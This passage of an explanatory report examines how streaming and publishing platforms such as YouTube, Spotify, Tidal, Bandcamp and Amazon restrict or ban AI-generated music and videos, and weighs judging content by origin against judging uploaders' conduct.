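The 50 million exclusions probably had less effect than one might expect. Wu and colleagues found that Spotify's recommender rarely suggested generated tracks even in 2025, so many of the excluded tracks would have received few recommendations anyway. The AI personas, of which Spotify has labelled only thousands, may matter more to listeners because a few of them had large audiences. Tubefilter (2026) reports that SlopTracker, a campaigning website that lists AI artists on Spotify, claims 49 uploaders have taken about $2.5 million from real musicians. That would average about $51,000 each. The estimate seems to assume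 that people would otherwise have played human music.

### Loss of payment

YouTube announced on December 4, 2026 that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription royalties. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026), "That money should benefit the people who make the music." The tracks remain on YouTube and can earn advertising income, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties.

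Uploaders lose very little if their songs play mostly to non-subscribers, with advertisements. YouTube identifies the tracks using its own software, uploaders' declarations and watermarks, according to *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times interview with Diab. Diab said that "low-effort music" was taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect on them so far wasn't significant.

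Those two statements can both be true, because generated songs that receive few plays take very little from each artist. Music executives had lobbied for the change for months, and may have been more concerned about future growth than present losses.

Spotify has no such rule, and Houghton reports that it still pays standard royalties on legitimate plays of AI-generated songs. But since 2024 a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn any recording royalties from Spotify. This threshold applies equally to a beginner's first recording, but Spotify presents it as a defence against people making money from AI-generated tracks, Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*.

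The threshold makes Michael Smith's method of fraud harder, though not impossible. His bots could play 661,440 songs a day across four services. If a quarter of those plays had been on Spotify and spread evenly over 100,000 songs, each song would have had about 600 plays a year, below the 1,000 needed to earn anything. With 60,000 songs, each would have passed 1,000 while averaging fewer than three plays a day.

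YouTube's rule against repetitive content applies to ordinary video whether or not it was made with AI. In July 2025, YouTube renamed the rule, replacing "repetitious" with "inauthentic", and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos, such as those made from a template with little variation. A channel that breaks the rule can lose its income from YouTube, but its videos stay up. Kapwing's estimate of slop channels' income, published a few months later, may include channels that YouTube had already stopped paying, so it doesn't show that the rule failed.

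In March 2025, YouTube cut off advertising income for Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that made fake film trailers by mixing AI-generated images with real footage. It restored the income after the channels began labelling their videos as fan or concept trailers. They later dropped those labels, and in December YouTube closed both channels under its rules on spam and misleading descriptions, which apply whether or not a video uses AI.

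### Limits on uploads

In September 2023 Amazon limited publishers on Kindle Direct Publishing to three new titles a day. It said it hadn't seen a surge in publishing but wanted to prevent abuse. Publishers could ask for an exception. Amazon can enforce the limit without determining whether a person or an AI wrote a book, so the limit avoids detection errors.

Amazon's limit of three books a day is also very generous, since it lets a single account publish 1,095 a year. The most prolific new author in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample had 456 books, which someone could publish in 152 days without exceeding the limit. Monthly releases on Amazon more than doubled between late 2022 and late 2025, so the limit evidently didn't stop the growth. It may have stopped a few people from publishing thousands of books each, but the monthly totals don't measure output per person.

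A lower limit would catch more people who publish in bulk, but it would also delay a small press putting its old catalogue online. Suno applies its limit earlier, to downloads, so it affects only generated songs. Distributors could also limit uploads, although many attract customers by offering unlimited releases for a flat fee.

### Tidal's and Bandcamp's bans

In June 2026 Tidal began labelling wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them. Its head, Robert Andersen, wrote in November that this hadn't been enough. Houghton reports that from December 9, Tidal will delete such tracks from its catalogue, forbid distributors to deliver them and reject any submission marked in its data as made entirely by AI tools. The same rules apply to Tidal Upload, which lets artists submit music directly.

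None of the reports Boles reviewed describes an appeals process. At the highest error rate the detector's supplier acknowledges, Tidal would wrongly reject about 20 human-made tracks a day. A wrong label harms a musician less than the loss of her release, so Tidal needs stronger evidence for a ban than Deezer needs for a tag.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went further in January 2026 and banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI* reports that the site may remove anything it suspects of being generated and asks users to report suspicious music. TechRadar doubts that this can work when so few people recognise generated songs, but notes that Bandcamp is in a better position than most because it doesn't rely solely on streaming. People who use bots to collect streaming royalties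 have little reason to upload to a site that sells music.

The Fader says the French service Qobuz prohibits fully generated music, but Giella says Qobuz labels it and keeps it out of recommendations.

ARIA, which compiles Australia's charts, instead counts a recording as AI-generated if AI produced the lead vocal or a key instrumental performance. Tidal judges only recordings and takes no action over compositions that AI wrote. The table applies the three sets of rules to some borderline songs.

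| Recording | Tidal accepts it | Bandcamp accepts it | ARIA's charts accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A band plays and sings a chatbot's lyric | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| A person sings over a generated backing track | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A band plays, and AI generates the lead vocal | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Suno performs a lyric that a person wrote | Probably not | No | No |

The last row covers Xania Monet's songs, for which Telisha Jones writes the lyrics. Boles says Tidal will keep tracks where a human artist still "writes, performs or produces", which might allow these songs to stay. But Tidal would probably have to remove them under its own definition, which concerns the recording.

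Tidal's ban also conflicts with Suno's agreement with Believe and TuneCore, which makes songs from Suno's new model eligible for distribution. TuneCore will have to send those songs to some services but not to Tidal. Uploaders of fully AI-generated tracks also have one more reason not to declare them as such, because Tidal rejects the tracks if they do.

### Platforms that also promote generated work

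Diab told Axios that YouTube's history as a site for users' own uploads makes it reluctant to ban whole categories that might find an audience, and that it prefers "guardrails while allowing potentially new things to grow". YouTube has reduced recommendations of low-quality generated music, but he said musicians shouldn't lose income or recommendations for using Google's Lyria or another AI product to help make a song. His reasons are plausible, but a ban would also be awkward for Google, which owns YouTube and wants people to use its own music and video generators.

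Meta has promoted generated video more openly and built the Vibes feed for it. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that AI would add another huge body of content to what friends and professional creators post, and argued that this would make good recommendation systems more valuable. If he is right, more uploads benefit Meta as long as people keep watching.

Spotify has signed deals that will let subscribers make AI remixes, and artists with Believe and TuneCore can choose whether to take part. SoundCloud works with the AI companies ElevenLabs and Moises while promising to protect musicians from slop. Both services are trying to encourage the uses of AI that artists have agreed to and restrict the rest.

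Some critics also distrust Spotify's motives because the journalist Liz Pelly has reported that it filled playlists with background music by "ghost artists", licensed at lower royalty rates. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) gives the example of Johan Röhr, whose music has appeared under more than 656 names. Musicians feared that Spotify would replace such music with its own generated tracks. Excluding AI personas should make that harder, but the rule still lets human musicians use hundreds of invented names.

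### Whether to judge origin or conduct

Supporters of bans object to spam, but also to a single AI-generated track uploaded honestly. Subvert, a music co-operative that accepts only human-made work, argues that developers trained the leading generators on millions of artists' work without consent, and that the output devalues those artists' labour. It also wants listeners to be able to trust that artists made the music they find there. Bandcamp similarly wrote that music is "much more than a product to be consumed".

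The argument about consent weakens as developers license their training data. Tidal acknowledged in June that people disagree about whether music from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno now has licences from Warner and BMG, but Boles reports that Tidal's ban covers music made entirely with Suno. Tidal's stated reasons would apply even if all training data were licensed, since Andersen doesn't want musicians "buried under tracks no one asked for".

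Opponents reply that a service should punish what people do, such as running bots, copying a singer's voice or uploading thousands of near-identical tracks. Spotify took this position in 2025, when it said it didn't police artists' tools. YouTube takes a similar approach with its new voice detector, which lets participating singers choose whether to have the AI imitations it finds of them removed.

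Judging music by its origin also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Randy Travis, an American country singer, lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a new song. Another singer recorded the vocal, and AI made it sound like Travis. Travis approved the song, but a rule against AI lead vocals might still exclude it, depending on how the service interprets "generated". Someone whose disability prevents her from singing or playing may rely on a generator for the whole recording, and a ban would exclude her even if the detector worked perfectly. A service could make exceptions, but then it would have to ask people for medical information.

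Judging conduct seems a better way to tackle fraud than judging AI use, since most fake plays on Deezer appear to involve music that isn't fully AI-generated. A few people also account for much of the bulk uploading, so a rule against it could remove more than half of the generated tracks in Wu and colleagues' study even if it caught only the most prolific 3% of AI artists.

The rest would be harder to reach in this way. Tidal receives about 2.4 million generated tracks a month, and Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers. If each subscriber released just over one song a month, they would match that total without anyone behaving like a spammer. Conduct also takes time to observe. Smith's bots kept earning for years after a distributor first noticed signs of abuse.

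A service that mainly wants to protect its royalty pool can therefore get most of that protection by punishing fraud and mass uploading. A service that wants to promise subscribers a catalogue made by people has to judge whether music is AI-generated, and should let musicians appeal its mistakes.

### What happened after the measures began

Restrictions at one service don't seem to have reduced uploads. Deezer's daily count of AI-generated tracks more than quadrupled between April 2025 and June 2026, although Deezer was excluding them from recommendations for most of that time. Tidal had already stopped paying for such tracks when it found that they made up 43% of deliveries.

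This is weak evidence against either measure. A distributor can send a song to many services at once for no extra charge, so an uploader who earns nothing on Tidal has no reason to leave it out. YouTube's decision could matter more because YouTube paid the music industry over $8 billion in the year to June 2025, according to Constantin. Uploaders might respond only if Spotify and the other large services made the same change.

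Deezer's listening figures don't settle the matter either. Genuine plays of generated tracks are a tiny share of streams, but Deezer excludes these tracks from its recommendations, and nobody knows what the share would be if it didn't. Deezer could find out by lifting the exclusion for a small random group of users for a month, though some of them might object.

Spotify probably has better evidence than it has announced. EconoTimes reports that Spotify studied tracks that people ignored, rejected or skipped, then revised its filters over six months. The announced totals count tracks and profiles, but skip rates for recommended songs before and after the change would be more useful. When Spotify announced the persona rule, Tubefilter reported that people were still complaining about generated songs in their weekly playlists. A count of such complaints since then would help, although publicity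 about the badges might prompt more of them.

For video, Kapwing reported in January 2026 that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels it had identified on YouTube were gone or had lost their videos. So YouTube does remove some large channels, but other channels could have taken over their audiences. TikTok could easily compare what people watch before and after they move its slider, but nobody outside the company can.

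Tidal has said it will keep publishing its findings after December 9. Boles suggests watching whether the 43% share falls, which would indicate that distributors had stopped sending generated tracks. But the share would also fall if uploaders learned to disguise their songs. Tidal could distinguish between the two by rescanning accepted tracks with an improved detector and publishing how many generated ones it had missed. YouTube's results will be harder to assess, because Diab declined to tell the Financial Times how much AI-generated music is on the service.
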